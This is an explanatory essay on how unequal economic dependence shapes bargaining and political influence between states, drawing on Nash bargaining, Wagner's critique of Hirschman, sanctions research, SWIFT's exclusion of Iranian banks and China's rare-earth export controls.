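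These experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions more than the exact numbers. A drop of 10 in B's fallback may well lower B's payoff by less than the 5 that Nash's rule predicts. Governments have advisers and much more at stake, so they might exploit a strong position more fully than the participants did, but experiments of this kind cannot show whether they do.

### Hirschman on bargaining power

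Hirschman discussed bargaining power in a note in his 1945 book, five years before Nash's paper. He used the contract curve, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. He distinguished between getting a better point on a given curve and shifting the curve itself.

In the example, A's greater skill raises its share from 65 to 77.5, a better point on the same curve of possible deals. A drop in B's fallback changes which deals are possible. When the fallback is 10, B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 90. When it is 0, A could in principle get everything. This lengthens the curve without moving it, since there is still 100 to divide. The curve would move only if what the two sides want or can produce changed, for instance if B's farmers switched to a crop that only A buys.

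An outsider who sees A's terms improve may not be able to tell whether A has bargained more skilfully or B's fallback has got worse, but B needs to know. B could respond to A's skill by hiring better negotiators. If its fallback has got worse, better negotiators would still help, but B would remain exposed until it rebuilt its stocks or its ability to produce what it needs.

### What can outweigh dependence

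A party with a good fallback can still do badly if it is in a hurry. In the model of offers and counter-offers, each side's share of the surplus depends on how patient it is. A party's discount rate measures how fast a future gain loses value to it. If the offers follow each other quickly, A's weight is B's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If A's rate is 5 per cent a year and B's is 15 per cent, A's weight is 15/20, or 0.75, and A gets the 77.5 in the table even if B is just as skilful.

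The split is even more lopsided if each round of delay costs each side a fixed sum. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that the side with the lower cost then gets the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, and nearly all of it otherwise, however small the difference in costs. Real negotiations are probably not so sensitive, but the result shows that a model's predictions can depend heavily on how it represents the cost of waiting.

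A party's attitude to risk also affects its share. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), both sides choose how tough to be, and greater toughness always brings some risk that the talks will break down. The more risk-averse side gets a smaller share. This could add to the effect of a bad fallback, since a country that would face hunger after a breakdown has good reason to avoid risking one. It could also reduce that effect if the government with the better fallback is more cautious.

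In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), Wagner, a critic of the idea that unequal dependence is in itself a source of political influence, points out that the needier side can be expected to get worse terms only if both sides discount the future at the same rate. The less needy side may be the more impatient. Suppose that A faces an election in a few months and wants an agreement to show voters, so its discount rate is 15 per cent while B's is 5 per cent. A's weight is then only 0.25. With the original fallbacks of 40 and 10, A gets 52.5 and B gets 47.5. Even if B's fallback drops to 0, A gets only 55, whereas it would have got 65 with B's fallback still at 10 if both had been equally patient.

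## When economic dependence buys political concessions and when it does not

A has so far used its stronger position to get a larger share of the money. Hirschman was more interested in whether a state like A could also change its partner's politics, for instance by getting it to join an alliance. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner argued that a partner's greater dependence does not imply that A can do this. His reasoning is hard to fault given his premises, but dependence can matter in recent models without some of those premises.

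### Why a political concession has a price

Wagner starts with two governments, A and B, that know what they want and can weigh money against political aims. They bargain over the economic gains from their relationship until no other deal would make both better off. His main conclusion needs only this property of the Nash solution, not a particular split of the surplus. A has already used its bargaining strength by the time they agree. With fallbacks of 40 for A and 10 for B, for instance, the split of 65 and 35 already reflects A's better fallback.

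Now suppose A also wants B's vote at an international conference, and voting A's way would leave B worse off by 5. A has to offer B something for the vote, such as a better price for B's exports. Threatening to end the relationship unless B votes as asked and still accepts 35 would not work. If such a threat could take another 5 from B, A could have used it to get 5 more in money, and the two would have settled on 70 and 30 in the first place.

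If A values the vote at 8, they can make a deal, because B will accept anything above 5 and A will pay anything below 8. If they split the difference, A pays 6.5 and ends up with 66.5, counting the value of the vote, while B ends up with 36.5. If A values the vote at only 3, there is no deal, because A would have to pay at least 5 for it.

The calculation is the same no matter how unequal their dependence is. If B's fallback drops to 0, A gets 70 and B gets 30, but B still loses 5 by giving A its vote. A will still buy the vote if it is worth 8 to A, but not if it is worth 3. The weaker side can buy influence in the same way. If A could make a political concession that lost A 5 and gained B 8, B would pay for it.

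Dependence might still have an indirect effect. A government that has become poorer may need money more badly and accept 3 for a vote when it once wanted 5, but A would still have to pay for the vote.

Wagner's argument suggests that when Germany paid more than world prices for its neighbours' crops in the 1930s, it may simply have been buying political support. That would help to explain why Ritschl found so little exploitation, since a state that is paying for support has less reason to press its partners for better prices. Some readers thought this was all Hirschman had meant. Wagner points out that Hirschman accepted that such subsidies could buy influence but denied that they were necessary, because he thought ordinary trade between large and small countries already contained the potential for power. Wagner also doubted that the mere possibility of governments paying for influence could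 justify Hirschman's proposal to limit national sovereignty.

### A state that already charges the best possible tariff

A large country that taxes its imports can push down the price that foreign sellers receive, because many of them would rather accept less than lose the market. The tariff that leaves the importing country best off is its optimal tariff. Wagner concludes that a large state that charges its optimal tariff cannot use its trade for political influence.

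A state that has kept its tariff low can threaten to raise it unless its partner makes a political concession. The partner will believe the threat because the state would gain from carrying it out. Once the tariff is at the level that benefits the state most, raising it further would hurt the state itself, so the threat is no longer credible.

However, the state may still be able to offer a tariff cut. A small cut from the optimal tariff loses A almost nothing, while B gains from any cut. Suppose A would pay 100 for its first unit of imports and 1 less for each further unit, while B's cost of supplying a unit starts at zero and rises by 1 with each unit. If A cuts its optimal tariff by a tenth, it loses about 4 and B gains about 57. A could offer this cut in return for any political concession that A values at more than 4 and B would make for less than 57. Wagner's corollary therefore seems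 too strong, because a state that has lost the threat to raise tariffs can still gain concessions by offering a small cut, at little loss to itself.

Wagner warned against equating market power with bargaining power. An oil exporter may already charge the price that earns it the most, but a sudden interruption in supply could hurt the importing country's government more than the market price reflects, especially if the government has to ration fuel.

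### When the premises fail

Competing firms set the prices in most trade, and governments often do not bargain over them, so a government may have leverage that nobody has used. If the market gives A and B 50 each, for example, A could push for more. But unused leverage alone does not overturn Wagner's argument. As long as A can demand money, it does better to ask for 5 than to ask for a vote that B would pay 5 to avoid and that is worth only 3 to A.

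The result changes if A cannot take the money. A trade agreement may fix tariffs, for example, or B's government might fall if it openly paid tribute. Suppose the split is fixed at 50 each, and A and B can bargain only over the vote. Without the vote, their gains over their fallbacks are 10 and 40, which multiply to 400. If B gives A the vote, the gains are 13 and 35, which multiply to 455. Nash's rule predicts that B will give A the vote, even though B loses more from this than A gains.

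In this case, the outcome does depend on how unequal their dependence is. If they were stuck with 65 and 35 instead, each would gain 25 from the relationship, and giving up the vote would lower the product of their gains from 625 to 560, so B would keep its vote. Governments can often move money indirectly, through aid, loans or purchases, so few real relationships are likely to match this example exactly. But many probably have some limit on what one government can pay another.

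Wagner's argument also looks different if the parties bargain in stages. Suppose B agrees to take 35 and then builds a port useful only for trade with A, while its dealings with other countries lapse. B's fallback drops from 10 to 0. If A can reopen the agreement, it can now push B down to 30. Economists call this hold-up. One party makes an investment that pays off only within a relationship, and the other then uses it to demand better terms.

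Hold-up explains how A can gain new leverage after a fair bargain, but not why A would take a political concession instead of the extra 5 in money. One possible reason is that private firms have already signed contracts that fix prices and quantities. If the governments start a dispute later, they may find it easier to negotiate over policy than to rewrite thousands of contracts.

### Joint threats

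Wagner considered only two parties and one economic relationship. He expected unequal dependence to matter even less among many states, because they could form other coalitions. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) reach a more worrying conclusion about a state that can coordinate many relationships at once, which they call a hegemon. They trace its power to joint threats, in which cheating in one relationship brings exclusion from several.

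Suppose B buys machines from A's factories, and this trade is worth 15 to B over the coming years. B would also like to borrow from A's banks, which would be worth another 8. But if B took a loan and refused to repay it, B would keep 10 and lose only the 8 from future borrowing, so the banks will not lend. A's government then announces that a default will also end the supply of machines. B would now lose 23 by defaulting, so the banks can safely lend. B is 8 better off than before, and it would accept political demands that leave it up to 8 worse off to keep the arrangement.

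In this model, B complies voluntarily, and A's threat creates value because the loan would not exist without it. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same economists apply the idea to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which offers developing countries packages of loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods. A government that defaults on a loan risks losing the whole package, and China might ask for closer political alignment in return for providing it.

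A could also take its 8 in money by charging more for the loan. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon prefers money from industries that have little effect on the rest of the world economy, and prefers to change a target's behavior when the change affects other industries it cares about.

Their example is the American campaign against telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Suppose a European phone company would lose 5 by giving up Huawei's equipment. The technology becomes more valuable as more companies use it, so each company that drops it makes it less attractive to others, including those in countries the United States cannot pressure. The phone company considers only its own loss of 5, while the United States may value the wider effect at 8.

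This concession passes Wagner's test. The model gives a reason why a powerful state may often gain more from political concessions than the companies or governments that make them lose. The world as a whole may not benefit, however. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon adds value by enforcing agreements but destroys value by distorting the world economy in its own favour.

### Measuring power from trade

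Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, built a hold-up model that they could test with trade data. In the model, importers order in advance and cannot quickly find new suppliers. A dispute may then arise between two governments. Either can open negotiations, at a fixed cost, and threaten to withhold its exports in one sector, and the other can respond with the same kind of threat. They settle by Nash bargaining, so neither carries out its threat.

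A country's loss would be roughly the share of its spending that goes to the threatened imports, divided by their trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change. Suppose A and B have equal budgets for traded goods. B spends 10 per cent of its budget on chemicals from A, with an elasticity of 2, so it would lose about 5 per cent of its budget without them. A spends 2 per cent of its budget on textiles from B, with an elasticity of 4, so it would lose about 0.5 per cent. In the settlement, B gives A half the difference, or 2.25 per cent of its budget.

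In Liu and Yang's model, this payment can represent a political concession as well as money, but in either case A gains as much as B loses. The model therefore links dependence to the size of the concession again, but leaves open Wagner's question of when a state would choose a political concession over money.

Their measure of A's power over B follows the same logic. For each sector, they divide B's imports from A by B's total imports, then divide the result by the sector's trade elasticity. They add up the results across sectors and subtract the same sum for A's imports from B. Taiwan scores highly against many countries because its semiconductors are hard to replace.

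Liu and Yang calculated this measure for pairs of countries between 2001 and 2021. They compared it with a database of 6.7 million events between governments in those years, which software compiled from newspaper reports. The events include ministerial talks, requests for meetings and appeals for economic cooperation, and most do not concern trade disputes. Liu and Yang left violent and military events out of their main analysis.

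Liu and Yang found that when the gap in power between two countries widened by one standard deviation, their contacts in the following year increased by 38.4 per cent on average, or by 18.8 per cent at the median. They followed each pair over time and allowed for changes in total trade and in the difference in size between the two economies. The result was very similar when they left out every pair that included China, the United States or Russia.

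Closer contact might itself change trade, or something else might change both. To deal with this, Liu and Yang predicted changes in power from what each country had imported before 2000 and later changes in exporters' shares of the world market. For example, if a country had long imported a lot of chemicals and Germany's share of the world chemicals market grew, Germany would gain power over that country without either government planning it. These predicted changes also led to more contact. The estimates varied widely between sectors, but those that contributed most to the overall estimate were close to it.

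Two further findings support their interpretation. The effect was larger in sectors where a cut-off should hurt most, namely those with low trade elasticities, complex products or goods that the American government classes as critical. Liu and Yang also found no clear effect among the fifteen countries that had joined the European Union before 2000, which are much less free to threaten each other's trade.

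This is good evidence that unequal dependence changes how governments deal with each other, but it does not show that the weaker side gives in. Liu and Yang count contacts without recording who won, so a meeting called to resist a demand counts as much as one called to accept it. They acknowledge that they cannot assess the outcomes, because nobody knows what would have happened without the contacts. Matteo Iacoviello, commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of “International Power” by Ernest Liu and David Yang*, noted that the measure of contact between the United States and Saudi Arabia rose both after an arms deal and after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

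Clayton and colleagues come closer to observing concessions. They used language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for government pressure, including threats not yet carried out. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* reports that Western companies had largely complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. But this evidence is about companies, and a government may find it harder to give way on foreign policy.

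Governments at least seem to behave as if dependence matters. Liu and Yang studied close elections that changed a country's government and thereby its relations with other countries. When relations worsened, the other countries increased their trade power over it, mainly by importing less from it. A worsening of one standard deviation moved a country's power over its partner from the median to the 85th percentile. This would be an expensive mistake if unequal dependence had no political consequences, although some of these governments may have feared losing supplies in a war rather than having to make concessions.

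The measure also leaves out what a country would lose if its customers stopped buying, which was much of what worried Hirschman. It counts only what the country would lose if its suppliers stopped selling. In the model, losing a market does exporters little harm because they can move their workers to other jobs. In a 2024 draft of the same paper, contacts did respond more strongly to dependence on imports than on exports. But Bulgaria had good reason to fear losing Germany as a customer. Liu and Yang accept that export markets matter more when sellers earn more than their costs, as Bulgaria's farmers probably did in selling to Germany.

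This choice can change who appears to be stronger. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *When global trade is about more than money*, Yang said that China now had more trade power over the United States than the United States had over China. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reaches the opposite result by estimating each country's losses if all trade between them stopped. China would lose 1.4 per cent of its economic activity and the United States 0.6 per cent. Nearly two fifths of China's loss would come from lost final sales, which Liu and Yang's main measure does not count. The imbalance is much clearer between the United States and its neighbours. If the United States and Canada stopped trading with each other, Canada would lose 9.3 per cent and the United States 1.0 per cent. If the United States and Mexico did so, Mexico would lose 10.9 per cent and the United States 0.6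 per cent.

### Whether the weaker side believes the threat

A threat to stop trading works only if the other side believes it. In Liu and Yang's main model, such threats are easy to believe because a country loses nothing by withholding its exports. In reality, carrying out a threat often hurts the country that made it. Frieden and Lake (2026) think Americans, not foreigners, will likely bear the vast majority of the burden of recent American trade barriers. A government may impose such barriers anyway if it cares mainly about the industries they protect, but a target that expects voters to object may wait rather than concede.

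A state can therefore gain too much from trade to use it as leverage. Suppose A and B understand that B will show political restraint worth 8 a year to A, and that A will suspend trade for a year if B does not. If A gains 25 a year from the trade, renewed restraint would take more than three years to make up for the suspension. If A gains only 5, it would take less than a year.

Cao and He's *Dual Negotiation* models trade between a dominant country and a rising power. The dominant country can use trade to win political concessions only if the rising power gains enough from trade to make conceding worthwhile and the dominant country itself does not gain too much. More dependence on trade can therefore bring the two countries' policies closer together or push them further apart. In Wagner's argument, by contrast, how much the country seeking a concession gains from trade does not affect whether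 it gets one.

How much the two sides value what is demanded also matters. *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict* (Crescenzi 2003) considers a state, A, that demands something unrelated to trade, such as territory, from another state, B, and threatens to end their economic relationship if B refuses. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, the dispute may become military. Suppose the territory is worth 20 to each state, each has an even chance of winning a military dispute, and each would lose 4 by fighting, whether or not it won. On average, fighting would then leave B 6 better off than giving up the territory, and A 6 better off than leaving things as they are.

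With these figures, each side would accept an economic loss of up to 6 over the territory. If B would lose 25 from a break in trade, B gives in. If B would lose 3 and A would lose 10, A never makes the demand. If each would lose less than 6, trade restrains neither side, and the dispute becomes military. Dependence large enough to decide a minor dispute may have no effect on a major one. If the territory were worth 80 to each side, the limit would be 36, and B would refuse even if it stood to lose 25.

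Crescenzi finds that B will give in even if the break would cost A more than A could accept. This seems doubtful, since B might expect A to back down. A can make its threat more believable by issuing it in public, because leaders who back down from a public threat may lose support at home and credibility abroad. But a public threat also makes complying more embarrassing for B.

### Why governments use sanctions most where they work least

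Larger economic losses do not always bring larger political concessions. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product, but it did not withdraw until a military coalition drove it out. A year later, the United States put far milder pressure on Israel by withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees over the building of settlements in the occupied territories. After an election in 1992, a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements.

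The political scientist Daniel Drezner explains such cases by how much future conflict each side expects. A government that expects many more disputes with its opponent worries that any concession will strengthen the opponent in the next one and make the government itself look easy to pressure, so it holds out longer. An ally has less reason to worry about this and can concentrate on the immediate costs.

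Suppose A would lose 12 and B would lose 25 if they cut economic ties. If B is A's ally, it will accept any demand that makes it lose less than 25. If B is A's adversary and expects each concession to lead to an equal loss in later disputes, it will accept only demands that make it lose less than 12.5 immediately.

The same expectations make A more willing to impose sanctions on an adversary. If A counts half of B's loss as its own gain, because the loss weakens a future opponent, then A loses 12 by breaking off trade but thinks it gains 12.5. Against an ally, A would count only its own loss of 12 and would much prefer not to carry out the threat. Governments therefore tend to impose sanctions most readily on the countries least likely to give in.

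Drezner found this pattern in data on sanctions and in Russia's dealings with the other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia put economic pressure on its adversaries more often than on its allies and was willing to accept greater losses to do so, but its allies made far larger concessions. American economic pressure led South Korea to give up its attempt to acquire nuclear weapons in the 1970s, while North Korea in the 1990s would not make the concessions the United States wanted unless it was offered something in return.

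The difference in dependence still mattered. Drezner's model predicts larger concessions from both allies and adversaries when a break would hurt the target much more than the state threatening it. But researchers who study only the best-known sanctions will underestimate what economic pressure can do, because those cases mostly involve adversaries. Governments tend to pressure allies quietly, and the allies rarely complain in public. A record of imposed sanctions also leaves out threats that worked without being carried out.

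It is harder to tell how much of an ally's concession is due to economic pressure. Allies usually want many of the same things, so they may give up less by conceding, and some might have conceded without the pressure. These shared interests could also explain why allies concede more than adversaries, even if both worried equally about future disputes.

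## Networks in which one state controls a chokepoint

The United States has banned nearly all trade with Iran since 1995, so by 2012 it had almost no trade left to cut off. A measure based on trade between the two countries, such as Liu and Yang's, would have shown it having hardly any power over Iran. Yet that year the United States helped shut Iran's main banks out of the system that banks around the world use to arrange international payments.

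The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as a condition in which someone can exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. That position is usually a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain or network that others must pass through and cannot soon replace.

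### Why networks concentrate on hubs

Suppose 11,000 banks want to exchange payment instructions with one another. Linking every pair directly would take about 60 million connections, while linking each bank to one central hub would take 11,000.

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a hub of this kind. It carries instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they worried about depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

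Farrell and Newman give several reasons why such growth leads to more growth. A new bank prefers a network that already has many members, because it can reach more banks through it. One large system is also cheaper to run than several small ones, and the firm at the centre learns from handling so much business. Once most banks have joined, even a rival with a better product has to persuade many banks to move at about the same time, because a bank that switches alone has nobody to exchange messages with.

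Keohane and Nye expected these imbalances to shrink as other hubs grew and new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue that finance and the internet have instead become more centralised, though they accept that networks can change in the longer run. They exclude from their argument markets that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure, such as oil, where a buyer refused by one exporter can turn to another.

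A market with many sellers can still have a chokepoint if much of what they sell travels by the same route. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran disrupted this traffic by striking a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, while tankers carrying its own oil sailed freely. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) reports that energy prices soared and that the United States had to change its war aims.

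### Watching the traffic and cutting it off

A state with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone whose business passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe all the others. The state can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

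A state needs more than a hub within reach to exploit a chokepoint. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that the authorities should ask the banks. In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell told the economist Krugman that SWIFT also resisted the FBI with help from the US Treasury, which then saw protecting the financial system from American security agencies as part of its job.

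After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury reversed its position and issued its own subpoenas. SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, secretly began to hand over data. The network had changed little since the 1990s, so this shift is good evidence that domestic institutions matter independently of control of a hub.

A government may also be able to watch a network but not cut anyone off from it. About 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables, and American companies handle a large part of the world's data. American law let the National Security Agency compel these companies to produce foreigners' records. But the government had promised to let online business largely regulate itself, and it had few legal ways to make companies exclude anyone. It also believed that an open internet served American interests,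 so it might not have cut anyone off even with stronger laws.

SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union had no equivalent of the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, and its member states had to agree unanimously before it could act.

### Why a small flow can give great leverage

If a country stops trading with B, B can look for another partner. A state that controls a hub is harder to escape, because B needs the hub to deal with those other partners too. Bulgaria could at least ask British merchants to buy the crops that Germany no longer wanted. If Germany had also controlled the only practical way for those merchants to pay, Bulgaria would have struggled to sell to them even if they had wanted the crops.

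The fees for using a hub may be tiny compared with what depends on it. Suppose B's banks pay 1 a year to send messages, and these messages allow B's firms to export goods worth 100, on which they earn 30. Without the hub, some customers stop buying and exports fall to 60. The firms would earn 18 on these, but they must also pay middlemen a tenth of the goods' value, or 6, to arrange payment. B's firms now earn 12, a loss of 18 a year, while the hub loses 1 in fees.

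Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, the target must have no short-term substitute, and the controlling side must be able to do great harm to the target while suffering little itself.

China's hold on the medical mask market failed these tests. In January 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China curbed exports, Americans ran short. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. The United States has less power as a customer than its size suggests, because it buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. Brazil and China set records for total exports in 2025, although American tariffs sharply reduced their sales to the United States.

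### The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, which had its own worries about the nuclear programme, prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, including the central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them.

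The American threat worked on SWIFT and the EU without the United States having to carry it out. But the threat of exclusion did not stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran did not give in quickly once it was cut off. It signed an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015, more than three years after losing access. It then removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in July 2015 that the deal would be "made or broken" by whether the United States wanted to lift the sanctions. By then Iran was bargaining to end losses it was already suffering.

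Farrell and Newman present this as a case of chokepoint power, and the negotiations do show that Iran wanted its banks reconnected. But Iran also faced other sanctions at the time. The United States had just passed a law that threatened to cut foreign banks off from American finance if they dealt with Iran's central bank, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. Exclusion from SWIFT probably made it harder to collect payment for the remaining oil, but its separate effect can't be worked out from the total loss.

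In 2013, Iranians elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to improve relations and ease the sanctions. The United States also conceded that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. Economic pressure may have helped elect Rouhani, but an agreement might not have followed if the United States had kept demanding an end to all enrichment.

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and threatened SWIFT again. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT had more to fear from the United States than from the EU and still disconnected important Iranian banks. It maintained that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had thought that the United States might struggle to act against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Belgium.

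But Iran did not make the concessions the United States wanted. From 2019 it broke the agreement's limits on enrichment, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 3.67 per cent the agreement allowed. American demands had widened to include Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, and Iran had less reason to trust a promise of relief from a government that had just abandoned the last one. Control of the chokepoint let the United States impose a loss both times, but Iran made large concessions only when offered terms it could accept and had some reason to believe.

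### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. According to Fishman, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would shrink the US economy by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion.

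That estimate seems very high, and China has not restricted neodymium itself, although many of the restricted magnets contain it. But even a hundredth of that loss would exceed China's entire earnings from these exports.

Rare earths fit Farrell and Newman's account of networks less well than SWIFT does, because a carmaker's reason for buying Chinese dysprosium doesn't depend on whether other carmakers buy it. China's position rests mainly on refineries and mines that others cannot build quickly, so China looks more like the hard-to-replace supplier in Hirschman's theory.

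On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Exports slowed sharply while officials worked through the applications, and carmakers were soon short of magnets. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of the Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines. The licences applied to every country, so the shortages also hit firms in countries outside the dispute.

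In May the two governments agreed to cut their new tariffs, and the American rate fell from 145 to 30 per cent. When China was still slow to issue licences, the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. It lifted those restrictions by early July, after China agreed to speed up approvals. That month it also allowed the chip company Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked this to the deal over magnets.

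The quarrel restarted on 29 September, when the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on equipment and technology for processing them. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This rule would have given China a say in trade between other countries. As Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out, the United States has long used the same kind of control on semiconductors.

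Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent. China suspended the October controls for a year, agreed to buy American soybeans and promised to act against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl.

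The October concessions were mostly a response to a threat, since most of the new controls had not yet taken effect. But the spring shortages had shown what China could do, and the April licences were still in force. The cut-off and the threat therefore worked together, and we can't tell whether the threat would have achieved as much without the earlier cut-off.

Some of what the United States gave up has other explanations. A tariff of 145 per cent had nearly stopped much of the trade with China and was hurting American importers, so Trump might have cut it anyway. Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission to sell the H20, and part of the administration wanted Chinese firms to rely on American chips. The ownership rule is stronger evidence of Chinese leverage, because the United States dropped it only weeks after introducing it. But China also made concessions, perhaps because of the threatened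 tariff. The United States mostly gave up measures it had added during the quarrel, and it kept its older controls on the most advanced AI chips in the truce.

China's exports of rare earths to Japan fell in 2010, during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had detained. China restricted the exports on purpose, but the encyclopedia entry *Weaponized interdependence* records a disagreement over whether this was coercion or an industrial policy already under way. China was then using export quotas, which the World Trade Organization ruled against in 2014. In 2020 China passed an export control law that lets officials license goods one by one on grounds of national security. The licences also give the government information, since applicants have to explain who will use the material and for what.

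The truce was still in place in early December 2026, but only under a short extension. On 9 November, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to lapse, China extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters still need licences for the seven elements restricted in April 2025. A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but China still prohibits sales to the American military. Such short extensions let China maintain the threat of tighter controls without causing new shortages.

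### Whether using a chokepoint drives others away

Farrell and Newman expected other states to protect themselves or retaliate once a powerful state began to exploit its position. The reaction can spread well beyond the state being targeted. Suppose a country would lose 100 if it were cut off, and keeping an alternative ready costs 10 a year. The alternative isn't worth having if the country sees a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, but it becomes worth building if the country sees another one cut off and raises its estimate to 15 per cent.

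China seems to have reasoned this way after the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014. It launched its own payment system, CIPS, the next year. Fishman reports that CIPS now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is far smaller than SWIFT, and he thinks China wants it as insurance for a crisis rather than a replacement for the dollar system.

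States that want to leave a network need an alternative to move to. The dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, even though the freeze gave other countries a reason to abandon the dollar. The shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Fishman explains that these currencies looked just as risky because the governments that issue them had joined in the freeze. He therefore advises the United States to impose sanctions together with its allies whenever it can.

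Allies are also the countries best placed to build an alternative. Farrell and Newman cite an earlier argument by Drezner that the dollar system would most plausibly break down if America's allies left it. European governments had a motive to build an alternative after 2018, and in 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Few European firms were willing to risk their business in the United States to sell to Iran.

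Building alternatives to China's rare-earth refineries requires less coordination but a lot of time. *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026) describes a small refinery in New Hampshire whose owner has a $500 million Pentagon loan for a much larger plant, which will take 14 to 18 months to build. Most new American mines are years away, and Fishman puts the usual wait for a rare-earth mine at nine years. The Trump administration wanted to end its reliance on Chinese critical minerals by January 2027, but Reuters' *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026) found in July that American miners and processors were not ready. China's leverage is probably shrinking, but slowly enough for China to use it several more times.

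Fishman concludes that a state should save its chokepoints for important aims and avoid tightening restrictions step by step, since each step gives the target time to adapt. Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan doubt that a state can solve the problem by managing its own leverage well. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) summarises their argument that governments are caught in a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the others, which respond in kind. For example, the United States keeps the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. If the United States also blocks sales of older models, China might retaliate by withholding rare earths.

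If Farrell and his co-authors are right, a state that collects chokepoints can frighten others into building alternatives, even if it rarely uses its control. European governments have begun to pay for their own cloud services although the United States has not cut them off from American ones. That fits the argument, but these governments have also spent two decades watching the United States cut off other countries, so they may be reacting to its past use of chokepoints as well as to its control of them.

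## How the dependent side reduces its dependence

Dependent countries were trying to reduce their dependence long before anyone wrote about chokepoints. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own 1945 book for explaining how a large state gains power over a small trading partner without asking what resistance the imbalance itself might provoke. He found the same fault in dependency theory, a later school of thought that blamed poor countries' problems on their economic ties to rich ones.

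### Why the weaker side may try harder

A small country can assign its best diplomats to its relationship with a dominant partner, while the partner has many other matters to deal with. Hirschman thought this difference in attention favoured the small country, which might work harder to reduce its dependence than the large one worked to preserve it.

The small country may also care more about the outcome. In the invented figures for 1938, Germany could threaten Bulgaria with a loss of 60. If Bulgarians valued their independence at 70, the threat would fail. Outsiders could not have predicted this from trade statistics, and they easily underestimate how much hardship people will bear because determination is much harder to measure than lost exports.

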